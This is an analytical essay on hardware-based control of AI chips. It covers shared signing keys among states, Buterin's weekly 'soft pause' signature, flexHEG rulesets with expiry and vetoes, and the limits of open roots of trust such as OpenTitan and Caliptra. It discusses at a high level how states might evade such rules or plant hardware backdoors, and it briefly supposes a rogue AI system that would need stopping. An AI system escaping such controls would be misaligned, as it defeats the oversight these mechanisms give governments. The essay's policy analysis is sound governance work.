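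Suppose that in 2028 five states put their keys into a generation of chips with a five-year service life. In 2030 a coup brings a hostile government to power in one state. The other four can leave its key out of new chips, but the old ones will accept its signature until 2033. If those chips need all five signatures, the new government can stop them by refusing to sign, and if they need only one, it can license anyone.

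The four could replace the old chips at great expense, or they could use a provision the designers included from the start. If the chips carry one public key and the states hold shares of the matching private key, the holders can issue new shares to a different group without changing the chips, as Brandão and colleagues describe. However, enough of the old holders would have to cooperate and then destroy their old shares, because any k holders who kept theirs could still sign, and no holder can prove that they have destroyed every copy of a share.

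Reissuing shares doesn't help if the chips carry a separate public key for each state. A state could hand its private key to a successor but might keep a copy, and no one could force a hostile government to hand over its key.

A chip could instead have a permanent master key, used only to appoint and dismiss the licence signers. After the coup, the holders of the master key could dismiss the new government as a signer, unless it held enough of the key to block them. But whoever controlled the master key would have the most power, and the same problem arises whenever states can update a chip's rules.

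Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key could unlock only one batch. Designers could then choose new key holders for each batch. But if one batch went mostly to Europe and another to the Gulf, the signers could stop the Gulf's chips by refusing to use that batch's key. Sellers could prevent this by mixing the batches among their customers.

The old key holders would matter less as the stock of chips grew. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would increase tenfold in two years. At that rate, the chips that existed in 2028 would provide about a tenth of the total by 2030. But they might still provide most of the computing power in a country that couldn't buy newer ones.

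### A weekly signature for every chip

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) discussed the same kind of switch for a different reason. His critics had argued that superintelligent AI might be only about six years away, too soon for the defensive technologies he favoured to mature. He first proposed making the people who use, deploy or build AI legally liable for harm. If he became convinced this was too weak, he would want a global "soft pause" button that could cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years.

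Buterin proposed that industrial AI hardware contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives a signature once a week from each of three major international bodies. He did not name the bodies, but at least one would have no military affiliation. Consumer devices would be exempt.

The same three signatures would work on every governed chip in the world because they would not be tied to any specific device. He described the arrangement as "all-or-nothing", since no one could practically authorise one device without authorising all the others.

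Petrie's licences, by contrast, each contain a nonce from a single block. A universal signature can't contain every chip's nonce, so the chips would need another way to tell this week's signature from an old one. The bodies might number the signatures, and the chips might refuse any number they had already used. But a chip that had been switched off for months could still accept the signatures it had missed, unless it also had a clock that its owner couldn't change. Buterin's short sketch doesn't specify these details.

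Three bodies that wanted to favour one country could announce a pause, sign in secret and send that country the signatures. To prevent this, Buterin suggested that chips could require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where everyone could see and use them. A secret exemption would then be impossible as long as all governed chips followed the same rule.

The soft pause removes selective denial because any signature that works in France also works in Brazil, so the three bodies can't give signatures to France and withhold them from Brazil. Petrie and colleagues distinguish rules, which usually apply to everyone, from discretionary measures such as licences, which an authority can aim at one user. Buterin's proposal is a licence, but the three bodies can't aim it at one user.

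He particularly wanted to avoid exemptions for armed forces, which he considered the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and which governments usually exempt from their own safety rules. A shutdown order can apply to some parties and not others. In July 2026 Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the bill would require large developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off access to it, suspend a particular use or shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures. The Secretary could therefore stop one company's system and leave a military system running, which the soft pause would not allow.

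But a universal switch can still concentrate power, because all three bodies must sign and any one of them can stop every governed chip in the world by refusing. Requiring one body to have no military ties prevents two military bodies from keeping the chips running over its objection, but either military body can still stop them.

The internal rules of the three bodies matter just as much, although the chip cannot detect them. If one body needs a unanimous vote of its members before it signs each week, every member state has a global kill switch. If it signs automatically unless a majority votes to stop, no single member has one.

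Accidents could also stop all governed chips. If each of the three bodies missed its weekly deadline once in a thousand weeks, independently of the others, this would happen about once every six years. Any one of them could also prolong a pause by continuing to refuse to sign, so the limit of one or two years would hold only if all three kept to it.

### How many chips a universal stop would reach

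A soft pause would not affect chips made without the lock. Suppose every new industrial chip carried the lock from a certain date, and the world's computing power then grew tenfold in two years, as in the forecast that Barnett and colleagues cite. The older chips would provide 10 per cent of the total, and a pause could stop the other 90 per cent. For a pause to stop 99 per cent, the total would have to grow a hundredfold. The same researchers cite a forecast of that much growth from 2025 to 2030.

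These rough figures leave out consumer hardware, which would reduce the pause's reach, and the retirement of old chips, which would increase it. Growth might also be slower. Petrie cites an estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, reaching 90 per cent would take nearly three years. Companies would first have to design and manufacture the new chips, which usually takes years.

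Governments would therefore need to install the switch long before the emergency in which they wanted to use it. Buterin thought the ability to pause would do developers little harm until someone used it. That may be true of their daily work, but they would depend for years on three bodies that could stop them at a week's notice.

At the same rate of growth, a 90 per cent cut would return the world to the computing power it had about two years earlier. People would still have the software and methods they had developed since then, and would go on improving them. Barnett and colleagues therefore think a lasting halt might also require restricting research into better algorithms. Buterin saw his own proposal as a stopgap because he expected that anything that needed a supercomputer when he wrote would probably run on a laptop five years later.

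### Why an equal rule has unequal costs

Buterin wrote that if people must be limited, it is better to limit everyone "on an equal footing". He was objecting to plans for the United States to win a decisive lead and then impose limits on China. A universal signature applies the same rule to every country, but each country's losses would depend on how many chips it had, how many of those carried the lock, and what it used them for.

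In a hypothetical case, the larger of two countries has a million governed chips and 100,000 ungoverned ones, and the smaller has 100,000 governed and 50,000 ungoverned, all equally powerful. The larger country has more than seven times as much computing power before a pause but only twice as much during it, because it loses 91 per cent of its capacity and the smaller country loses 67 per cent. The pause makes the smaller country weaker in absolute terms but much stronger compared with its rival.

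A common licence discourages refusal because the country behind the refusal loses its own chips too, but this works poorly when that country has much less to lose. The smaller country might therefore persuade one of the three bodies to refuse, if it could. A threat to refuse can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt both sides. The officials of an international body could also make such a threat, since they own no data centres and would be harmed only through the states that appoint them.

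The ungoverned chips in this example might be old stock, secret stock or new domestic production. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a worldwide census of existing AI chips and expect it to find most of them, since a fairly small number of companies own the vast majority. They think it would be much harder to prove that no government has a secret data centre. A state that can make its own chips could also resume production without the lock, although other states might have time to react.

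Even if every chip in the world were governed, a pause would require a leading AI state, but not a lagging one, to give up the advantage it expected to gain in the next year or two. Aarne and Petrie similarly argue that states that would otherwise pull ahead give up a great deal by promising to preserve the balance of power.

Countries also differ in how much they rely on AI systems already in use. The lock stops a chip whatever it is computing, so a country that runs its customs service or its hospitals on AI would lose those services along with its experimental training runs. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* criticises existing controls as binary and calls for continuous ones.

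Under Petrie's usage allowance, licences can specify how much work a chip may do, so the signers could give every chip a tenth of its normal weekly allowance. This would achieve Buterin's 90 per cent cut on governed chips and let each owner decide how to use the remaining tenth. A hospital might manage on that, while a company in the middle of a large training run would probably have to abandon the run. The rationing would still favour countries with many ungoverned chips, but it would do less damage to everyday services than a complete shutdown.

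### When any one signature is enough

States worried about coercion could choose the lowest possible threshold. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of a set of major states could be enough to keep a chip running. No one's chips would then stop unless all of those states refused. This has the same effect as a stop command that all of them must sign, but it also works on an owner who would block such a command.

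The cryptography is simple because nobody has to split a key or combine shares. The chip stores one public key for each state and accepts an ordinary signature from any one of those states. It can also record which state signed, which a threshold signature may conceal.

If the five signers were the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and China, the EU could license a European company's chips on its own, even if the United States refused. A Brazilian company would need only one of the five to agree. An outage in Washington or a lost key in Tokyo wouldn't stop anyone's chips.

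Because any one of the five states can issue valid licences, each can keep its own chips running, however dangerous the other four think its AI projects are. If the greatest danger comes from these governments racing one another, the switch is useless against them. It would work against a terrorist group that no major state wanted to protect, or a rogue AI system that frightened all of them. Even then, a thief or an AI system that obtained one state's key could issue valid licences for any chip.

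The any-one rule would also make it harder to deal with chips that have supposedly disappeared. Aarne and Petrie describe a government that reports some chips as lost and moves them to a hidden data centre. Other states could regain confidence if they knew that nobody was licensing the missing chips. But under this rule the suspected government can sign for them itself. Petrie and colleagues note that it is harder to verify that a licence has not been issued than that it has.

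Smaller countries could still face a different kind of pressure. Suppose four of the five signers refuse to license a country's chips because of a border war. The fifth could then stop the chips by refusing too, so it may ask for a military base or a mining contract in return for keeping them running. The any-one rule therefore protects a small country only if at least two major states would each be willing to help it.

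| Scheme | Who can stop chips | Who can keep them running | Can one country be singled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded off-switch with k of n signers | Any n − k + 1 signers | Any k signers | Yes, because each licence is for one block on one chip |
| Buterin's soft pause | Any one of the three bodies | All three bodies together | No, if the signatures are public and all governed chips use the same keys |
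| Any-one-signature licence | All the listed states together | Any one listed state | Yes, but only if every listed state refuses to license it |

States could also combine features of these schemes. Five states might issue one weekly signature for all chips, which any three of them could produce together. No single state could then stop the world's chips or keep them running alone, and no group could single out one country. However, the states could not cut off a criminal group with 20,000 stolen chips without stopping everyone else's chips as well. A licence is useful against thieves and smugglers because it can be denied selectively, and Buterin had to give up that ability to protect countries from being singled out.

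None of the three schemes distinguishes a hospital's image scans from the training of a dangerous model. Petrie suggests that later versions might issue licences only for particular models or approved workloads. States could then refuse permission for one kind of computation without stopping the rest, but they would first have to agree on which computations to allow and who could change the list.

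## FlexHEG rules approved by several states

FlexHEG would let several states agree on which computations a chip may run and change the list later. David Dalrymple, a computer scientist at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), came up with the idea, and ARIA commissioned a three-part report on it, published in April 2025. Unlike a plain operating licence, a flexHEG device could allow a hospital's image scans while blocking the training of a very large model. But the states that control its rules can have a kill switch, because the rules expire.

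### A second processor beside the chip

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure, and all data going in or out would pass through a "guarantee processor" that could read, encrypt or block it. If sensors detected someone breaking into the enclosure, a circuit would wipe the device's secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

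The ruleset is software that runs on the guarantee processor. One simple rule would cap the computation used to train a single model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how devices could enforce such a cap across a large cluster. Each guarantee processor logs how many operations every chip has contributed to the data it holds, and attaches the log to any data it sends. The log has to list the chips separately so that no operations are counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the new result back. If A added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would record 5,000 operations when the two chips had performed only 3,000.

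Other rules might require a safety test partway through training, or prevent a powerful model from leaving flexHEG devices. Rules of this kind cannot achieve some aims, such as blocking only malicious uses of a chip. A chip that searches software for security flaws does the same calculations whether its owner wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

In *flexHEG*, a talk on the requirements for such a device, Dalrymple (2025) divided control over it between the owner and the authorities. The owner should be able to trust that no future update will help anyone spy on the data or tamper with it. The authorities should control only "availability", meaning whether a computation can run, and only through policies that they disclose. This protects the owner against surveillance, but a kill switch works by taking away availability, so how much protection the owner has against coercion depends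 on who can change the policies.

The hardware is some way off. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that chips with flexHEG built in would displace older chips in the most advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers began building it in. Even if that work had begun when their report appeared, the older chips would not be displaced before the end of 2028. Adding the guarantee processor to existing servers, for example by replacing their network cards, would be quicker, but the result would probably be easier to defeat.

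### One update from proposal to expiry

Aarne and Petrie propose a basic configuration in which several states or blocs act as approvers, and all of them must sign each new ruleset. Each ruleset has an expiry date, for example three months ahead, and a device locks down if its owner has not installed a newer one by then. A majority of the approvers can extend the current ruleset but cannot change it.

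Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and the European Union, and the manufacturer has put their three public keys into every guarantee processor. Ruleset 7 caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations and expires on 31 March.

In January, criminals use a model trained just below the cap to break into several power grids. The EU proposes ruleset 8, which would cut the cap to a tenth of its present level. Because the code is open, officials in Washington and Beijing can read it, compile it themselves and check that all three governments have the same file. Washington signs, but Beijing refuses because it suspects that the lower cap would hurt Chinese companies most. Any chip that receives ruleset 8 with only two signatures rejects it.

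Every governed chip would lock when ruleset 7 expired unless the approvers took further action. The United States and the European Union therefore sign an extension to 30 June, which doesn't require China's approval. The chips keep running, but under a cap that two of the three approvers now consider dangerously high.

In May, Beijing accepts a cap at a fifth of the old level, and all three sign. A cautious owner installs ruleset 8 the same day, after which the device cannot return to ruleset 7. A company in the middle of a large training run can wait until 30 June, when its existing rules expire. The new cap therefore doesn't bind everyone until almost six months after the attacks.

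In this example, a rule change needs all three signatures, so any one approver can block it. An extension needs two, so any two approvers can stop the chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie point out that under unanimity, the approver with the highest tolerance for risk decides how strict the rules can become. By the same logic, the most cautious approver decides how far they can be relaxed. The first ruleset would therefore matter a great deal, since states would find it hard to tighten or relax.

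Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures for minor changes, such as a new value within a range the approvers have already agreed on. If ruleset 7 had allowed any two approvers to set the cap anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, Washington and Brussels could have lowered it in January. This works because a device can easily check whether a number falls within a range. Checking whether a supposed security patch also contains a new restriction is harder, so patches would still need every signature, and one approver could block the repair of a known flaw.

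### Votes instead of vetoes

States could instead vote on rule changes. Each would have a set number of votes, perhaps based on its size or importance in AI, and a change would need k of the n total votes. Aarne and Petrie think even some large companies might have enough bargaining power to get a vote.

They expect any major state to insist on enough votes to block changes alone, and give that number as n − k, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number needed to pass a change. The correct number is n − k + 1. For example, if there are 100 votes and a change needs 67, a state with 33 votes can't block it because the others still have 67, so the state needs 34.

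A major state would want that safety because a rule that formally applies to everyone can still target one country. The other members could vote to slow down a type of chip or AI model used mainly in that country. They might do so over a political quarrel, or to force a leading AI state to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie see no clear way to guarantee that rules will be neutral.

These demands would raise the threshold. If a change needs 67 of 100 votes, a state needs 34 to block it. Only two states can then each have a veto, because three would need 102 votes. At a threshold of 68, a state needs 33 votes to block, so three major states could each have a veto, but only one vote would be left for the rest of the world. At a threshold of 90, five major states could hold 11 votes each and leave 45 for everyone else. But any group of smaller states with 11 votes could then also block a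 change, so the system would get closer to requiring unanimity as more states demanded a veto.

Letting a large majority overrule a single state could restrain a country that was using AI to gain power over all the others. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might accept this if they were unsure which of them would be overruled. That uncertainty seems to be missing today, since the United States and China can both see that they would be the most likely targets. They are more likely to demand vetoes, as Aarne and Petrie expect in their basic configuration.

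### Locked chips and secret extensions

The extension is meant to prevent blackmail. Without it, an approver could demand concessions from the others by threatening not to sign the next ruleset and to let everyone's chips lock. A lower threshold for an extension makes this blackmail harder.

But a low threshold makes it easier to cheat. Suppose all three approvers sign a stricter ruleset, and one later secretly signs an extension of the old ruleset. It could install the extension in a hidden data centre and keep training models that the new rules forbid, because the chips there cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists.

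The identity from the arithmetic of shared keys applies here too, so an extension that is harder to misuse is also easier to block. With three approvers, the choices are:

| Signatures needed for an extension | Approvers who can extend old rules in secret | Approvers who can lock the chips by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any one | All three |
| 2 | Any two | Any two |
| 3 | All three | Any one |

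Aarne and Petrie note that with a majority rule, two approvers could still hold the third hostage. The United States and the EU might threaten not to sign a new ruleset or an extension until China opens its market to their AI companies. Carrying out the threat would also lock their own chips, so it would be more believable if, as with Buterin's pause, they had much less to lose than China. Aarne and Petrie add that some people might welcome this leverage, because a group of states could use it to demand a fairer share of AI's benefits or higher safety standards.

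They also suggest two technical remedies for secret extensions. The first is remote attestation, in which a chip sends other states a signed statement of which ruleset it is running. A state that had agreed to ruleset 8 would have to show that its chips had installed it, and the chips could not return to ruleset 7 afterwards. However, a government could again report some chips as lost to explain why they send no statements.

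The second remedy would lock each approver's private key inside a separate flexHEG device. The device would number every ruleset and extension it signed, and would refuse to sign any that conflicted with one another. This would stop an approver from publicly agreeing to new rules while secretly extending the old ones. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. The other approvers would need to be sure that the key had never existed outside the device, and a state that broke into its own signing device could sign anything.

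Buterin's idea of making chips require proof of publication might also help, since it would prevent secret extensions. An approver could still extend the old rules openly, but the other approvers would know and could respond before the hidden data centre had done much work.

### When one state has escaped the rules

All of this assumes that the devices work. Aarne and Petrie consider a case in which one approver finds a flaw that lets it remove the rules from its own chips. It could then veto every change to the ruleset, leaving its rivals bound by restrictions that no longer applied to it. If its signature were also needed to keep the rules from expiring, it could withhold it and let its rivals' chips lock while its own kept running.

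The majority extension deals with the second danger, as long as the escaped state doesn't control enough signatures to block it. The other approvers can keep their chips running without its help, but they can't raise the cap on their own training runs, because that would be a rule change. They also can't repair the flaw on chips they don't control, since the escaped state would neither sign the patch nor install it.

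The approvers could agree in advance on an escape clause that lets any two of them suspend the rules if the third has escaped them. But a chip can only count signatures, not verify the accusation, so two approvers could use the clause to override the third's veto whenever they wanted. A clause that required proof of the escape would need evidence that a device could check, and the escaped state would be trying to hide it.

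The danger depends partly on the kind of flaw. If engineers have to open each enclosure by hand, a state can free its chips from the rules only slowly, and other states may notice, whereas a software flaw could free a very large number at once. The other states would then have to find their own way around the rules, or build chips without them, while the first state extended its lead. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make an enforced ruleset unacceptable to many of the states whose participation matters most.

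Their alternative is to use flexHEG only for verification. The devices would produce trustworthy evidence about what a state had computed, without blocking anything. If the evidence showed that a state had broken the agreement, or if that state stopped providing evidence, the others could immediately abandon the restrictions too. Nobody would hold a kill switch, since there would be no approvers and no rules that expire. However, such an agreement could collapse within days, because every state would have a great deal of unrestricted computing power ready for whatever the agreement had forbidden. Aarne and Petrie still lean towards verification, mainly because a cheating state would have less time to build a lead.

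A middle way is what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment. A chip's owner voluntarily puts it under a rule for a fixed period, say a year, and can't remove the rule until the period ends. Other states can check that the commitment exists. Two rivals could each make the same commitment for a few thousand chips at a time, so that neither had to commit all its chips first. They could also promise to renew well before the year was up, so each would have warning if the other meant to leave. No outside body could impose a new rule on either. An escaped state would still have an advantage, but only until its rival's commitment ran out, and it would have no veto to prolong that commitment.

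### A floor under coercion

If states choose enforced rules, they could limit the damage from a refusal by making the devices fall back on a restricted set of computations instead of stopping completely. Petrie and colleagues call this fallback a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights. It would permit those computations permanently, whatever the approvers did or failed to do.

The baseline might allow any computation on a small enough cluster. In a 2024 version of the proposal, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, the devices would identify one another and confirm that their combined computing power was below a limit. They would also let very little data leave the cluster, so that nobody could join many small clusters into a big one. For example, 1,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than three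 years at full speed to reach 10²⁶ operations. An owner could do a lot of useful work on such a cluster but could not quickly train a model that required that many operations.

The baseline could also allow particular workloads on clusters of any size if an authority had signed them as safe. A hospital could then keep running an approved diagnostic model after the main ruleset had expired. Petrie and colleagues imagine that most chips for running finished models might operate permanently under the baseline, so that only developers would need anything more.

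This would change the bargaining among approvers considerably. A refusal to extend the rules would interrupt AI research but leave most services running, and Aarne and Petrie think the extension might then be unnecessary. States might also be more willing to accept weighted voting, since a country that lost a vote could fall back to the baseline instead of installing a rule it strongly opposed. The baseline would help protect services such as hospitals, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

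It also strengthens the case for vetoes. Aarne and Petrie describe an argument for letting any approver stop the whole AI industry, because a technology that might endanger everyone should advance only with the consent of all the major powers. Such a veto is hard to defend if it also shuts down customs offices and clinics, but easier if it stops only research and development. The approvers would still have to distinguish research and development from other uses in a way that a chip could check, and they could still demand favours in return for letting research continue.

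The baseline is useful only if it is permanent, but permanence is also its main defect. If engineers find a loophole in it, they can't force owners to install a repair. If an approved model turns out years later to be dangerous, nobody can withdraw the approval. Better algorithms may also let a small cluster do what once required a large one. Petrie and Aarne add that the level is hard to set, since a generous baseline leaves little for the rules to govern and a very strict one is hardly better than a lock. Someone would also have to decide which workloads were safe. If each state could approve its own workloads, it could exempt itself from the common rules, but if all the approvers had to agree, one of them could keep a rival's most important model off the list.

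For these reasons, Aarne and Petrie expect early devices to have no baseline. Expiry would therefore stop the devices completely during the system's first years, when the approvers would have the least experience with one another.

### Binding future rule-makers

In Dalrymple's original vision, a ruleset would also restrict later rulesets. The approvers might promise, for instance, that no future rule would force a chip to report to a government or give anyone a remote off-switch. The device would enforce the promise by rejecting any update that broke it, even if every approver had signed the update.

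Dalrymple still listed this as a requirement in February 2025. Two months later, a report he co-authored concluded that it was probably not feasible, at least in early devices. Petrie and colleagues explain that engineers would need a precise language for writing rules, and would have to define ideas such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" in it. They would also need a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever change, and would have to get it right the first time. Even if they managed all this, the governments that write the rules might not want to limit their own power.

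Some restrictions would be much simpler to enforce than others. A device can't easily check whether a complicated update discriminates against Brazil, but it could reject any update that left fewer than three approvers or set an expiry date less than a month away. Such restrictions would prevent some of the crudest abuses, although two of the three approvers might always do what the third wanted.

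Aarne and Petrie also discuss a "ratchet", under which rules can only become more permissive. It needs very little engineering, because the designers only have to leave out the expiry date. Owners would then install an update only if it gave them more freedom, so no approver could use new rules to coerce anyone.

The drawback of a ratchet is that the rules have to start out strict. In the power-grid example, a ratchet would have made it impossible to lower the cap after the attacks, however many approvers wanted to. Aarne and Petrie can imagine states choosing a ratchet after a frightening incident. The states might forbid all large workloads on new chips at first, then permit specific ones as they learned more. Most existing chips would be unrestricted at that point, so the new chips could start out running approved models while research waited. The approvers could not revoke a permission,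 but they could delay one for a rival by withholding a signature.

### Moving control from one state to several

Washington now controls chip exports alone. Dalrymple said the devices should allow a switch to three approvers with equal vetoes without requiring new hardware. One state or a small group could control the rules at first and later admit others, using what he called "a quorum to change the quorum".

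Petrie and Aarne give a short program that shows how this could work. The device stores a list of authorised signers with their public keys, and a number k. When an update arrives, the device checks each signature against the list, ignores duplicates and signatures from anyone not listed, and accepts the update if at least k signatures are valid. The update can itself contain a new list and a new k. For example, if the United States were the only listed signer and k were 1, it could sign an update that adds China and the EU to the list and sets k to 3. Devices that installed this update would then accept only updates signed by all three.

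For this handover, the device requires only the consent of the state giving up control. China and the EU could ask for the handover but couldn't force it. The same is true at every later stage. If India wanted to join the three approvers, all three would have to agree to create a fourth veto, and each would have a reason to refuse.

The newcomers would also need to know that the handover was complete. A chip that had not yet installed the update would still accept updates signed by Washington alone, and Washington could sign a different one that kept the old list. The expiry date would force owners to install one of the two updates, but it wouldn't determine which. Remote attestation could show which signers a chip recognised, but not for a chip its owner had reported lost. The new approvers would also have to trust chips from production lines they had never inspected, a problem that Petrie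 and colleagues acknowledge for the early stages of international control.

The most important threshold in the system is the number of signatures needed to change the list of approvers. If two of three approvers can change it, they can expel the third and take away its veto over everything else. If all three must agree, the other two cannot expel a government even after a coup. In 2024, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues listed the implications of changing who can vote as an open research question.

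Petrie and colleagues sketch a path by which the United States might agree to a shared key. It begins with American export controls that require data centres abroad to install secure hardware. The technology matures, and then an AI incident convinces the major governments that they need common rules. At that point the United States would want rules on China's chips as well as its own. China would be very unlikely to accept a key that only the United States held, so the United States might have to share the key to get China to take part.

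That is a plausible bargain between two powers that each have something to offer. It is less reassuring to a buyer in the Gulf, because Washington could share control over chips in America and China while keeping sole control over those it had exported elsewhere. Dalrymple's criterion allows control to be shared more widely but doesn't require it. A buyer who wanted firmer assurance could ask for chips that recognised several approvers from the day of delivery. Failing that, the designers might build in a date after which the chip would no longer accept one state's signature alone. This would be another rule about future rules, simple enough for a device to check, but the seller would have to agree to it while it still had all the control.

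### States without a signature

In the basic configuration, no approver could pass a rule against another's wishes, so each would have strong protection against hostile rules from the others. They would have weaker protection against a stoppage, which takes only two of the three, and almost none against an approver that had secretly escaped. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that governments could write limits on the use of the system into their laws or constitutions. Those limits might restrain a government at home, but a foreign state harmed by a breach could not easily enforce them.

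Brazil, which has no signature in this example, depends on disagreement among the approvers. If Washington wants a rule that would hurt Brazil, Beijing or Brussels may veto it. Brazil would be better off than under a single American key, because it would need only one of the three approvers on its side to block a rule. It would need two to keep its chips from locking, but a lock caused by expiry would also affect the approvers, so they would have their own reasons to prevent it.

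Petrie and colleagues see a further benefit for smaller states. A powerful country that had accepted limits on its AI could not easily drop them when they became inconvenient, because it could not rewrite the ruleset alone. Its promises to weaker countries would therefore be more credible. This applies only to promises written into the rules, and the smaller states would have no vote on those rules.

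Outsiders would be most exposed where the approvers' interests coincide. All three approvers might prefer that nobody else develop advanced AI. They could sign a rule that allowed large training runs only at certain locations in their own territories, and call it a measure against proliferation. They could also require chips elsewhere to have individual operating licences, which would let them selectively deny use of those chips under a uniform ruleset. Every signature would be valid, and if a Brazilian company refused the update, its chips would lock when the old rules expired.

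Aarne and Petrie propose that smaller states could form a bloc and act as one collective approver. The bloc would have a real veto, which its members would have to share. Suppose 40 countries joined and the bloc's signature needed the support of 27. Any 14 members (40 − 27 + 1) could then block a rule by withholding their support. A single country would still have to persuade 13 others to join it, and a major power that wanted the rule could offer those countries aid or chips to approve it.

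## Open firmware and jointly supervised chip production

A rule that requires the signatures of three governments protects them only if the chip checks for all three. A manufacturer could build a guarantee processor that also accepts a fourth, secret key, and examining the official rulesets would not reveal this. Petrie and Aarne therefore want flexHEG devices to have an open design that anyone can search for backdoors.

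Petrie and Aarne set three separate requirements. The design must be open to audit, third parties must be able to verify that a device works as expected, and only the authorised signers may update it. Publishing the code lets outsiders read it and helps them check that the chip runs it, but does not affect who may sign new code.

### What an open chip checks when it starts

The closest thing in production to an open guarantee processor is an open root of trust, the part of a device that starts first and checks the code that starts after it. Google and its partners spent seven years developing OpenTitan, a root of trust on a separate security chip. Caliptra, founded by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a block of circuitry that companies can build into their own processors, including the GPUs that do most AI computing.

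A processor with Caliptra starts up roughly as follows:

1. Caliptra runs a short program from permanent memory, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture.
2. The program reads the next piece of firmware and computes its hash, a short number that would almost certainly be different if anyone had changed a single character.
3. It checks the signature on the firmware against a public key that the chip recognises, and refuses to run the firmware if the signature is invalid.
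4. It records the hash, so that the chip can later send an outsider a signed report of the firmware it loaded.

Because the code is public, an auditor in Brasília can read what happens at each step. The fourth step also helps her find out what a particular chip is running. She can compile the published firmware, compute its hash and compare it with the hash the chip reports. If the hashes match, and the hardware works as published, the chip loaded the code she read.

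Engineers are trying to make that comparison more precise. CHIPS Alliance (2026), which hosts Caliptra, announced a session at an October conference on a plan to list every package of server-management firmware in a public log that people can add to but not delete from. A device could then prove which listed packages it was running. If buyers insisted on such proof, a vendor could no longer secretly give one customer a special version.

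The third step determines who has power over the chip, and reading the code does not change who that is. The instruction to accept firmware signed with a stored key is the same whether the key belongs to Nvidia, the chip's owner or a group of three governments. A Brazilian official could read a new flexHEG ruleset and publish the line that would slow down Brazilian data centres, but she could not block the ruleset by refusing to sign it, because Brazil would hold no signing key.

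OpenTitan lets buyers take over firmware signing. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) presents this "ownership transfer" as a way for buyers to control their own updates without another party's co-signature. That is welcome in a laptop, but it would defeat a kill switch, because an owner who could sign new firmware could remove the licence check. A governed chip would have to prevent its owner from signing firmware, which the same open code could do with a different set of keys.

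### Open designs in AI hardware

OpenTitan has been on sale in Chromebooks since March 2026, in a chip made by the Taiwanese company Nuvoton. Google said then that it expected to have OpenTitan in its data centres later in the year. Neither use puts OpenTitan inside an AI chip. According to OpenTitan's timeline, the chip company Rivos took a step in that direction in October 2025, when it reported installing the secret keys in a root of trust based on Darjeeling, a version of OpenTitan for building into larger chips.

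Caliptra was meant for data-centre processors from the start. Around Caliptra's launch in 2022, SemiAnalysis got the impression from engineers that Microsoft and Google would require it in every computing, networking and storage-control chip they bought for their data centres (*Caliptra*). *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025), reports "broad adoption" since then but does not name an AI chip that uses it. Axiado, which makes security chips for servers, offers Caliptra as an option.

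There is little public evidence that leading AI chips rely on an open root of trust. When AMD (2026) launched its MI400 series of AI chips, it advertised secure boot and encrypted links but did not mention Caliptra, a project it helped to found, though the chips may still use it. According to dotmagazine (2026), Nvidia's H100 identifies itself with a secret that the manufacturer burns into the silicon, and customers can have its reports verified by a service that Nvidia runs. Google's TPU v5p, its own AI processor, relies on a Google security chip called Titan. Nvidia and Google thus each supply the means of checking the AI chips they design.

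Even if fully adopted, a root of trust would do much less than flexHEG. A root of trust mainly checks firmware when a device starts, while flexHEG's guarantee processor would inspect all the data going in and out of an AI chip as it worked. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much this inspection would slow the chip down.

### Why readable code doesn't prove what is in the silicon

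The open part of an AI chip would be tiny. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) puts the whole Caliptra subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates. That is about 6.6 million transistors, not counting its memory, or less than 0.01 per cent of the total in a chip the size of Nvidia's H100. A designer who wanted to hide a kill switch could put it elsewhere in the chip.

FlexHEG's guarantee processor would partly protect against a kill switch hidden in the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne favour placing the processor in the path of the data because a verifier would then not have to trust the chip's inner workings. A remote stop command would also have to pass through the processor disguised as ordinary data. But this placement would not protect against a hidden timer set to stop the chip in, for example, 2030, because the timer would not need a command.

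The open part could differ from its published design. Engineers use software to turn the published description of the circuits' logic into a detailed layout, which a factory then prints in silicon. Someone could add circuitry at either step, and the auditor might not detect it by comparing hashes, because the chip produces the report she relies on. An altered chip could report the hash of the published firmware while running something else.

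Ansari regards this kind of tampering as the most serious threat from a state. A well-equipped government laboratory can open a finished chip and edit its circuits with a beam of ions, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be implausibly expensive. A backdoor added during design, fabrication or packaging could affect an entire production run.

A public design can also contain a hidden flaw, and an enclosure built exactly to that design would have the same flaw. Aarne and Petrie cite two American cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, in which people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle flaws. They think such flaws could be even harder to find in the sealed enclosure, since physical security is a less mature science than cryptography.

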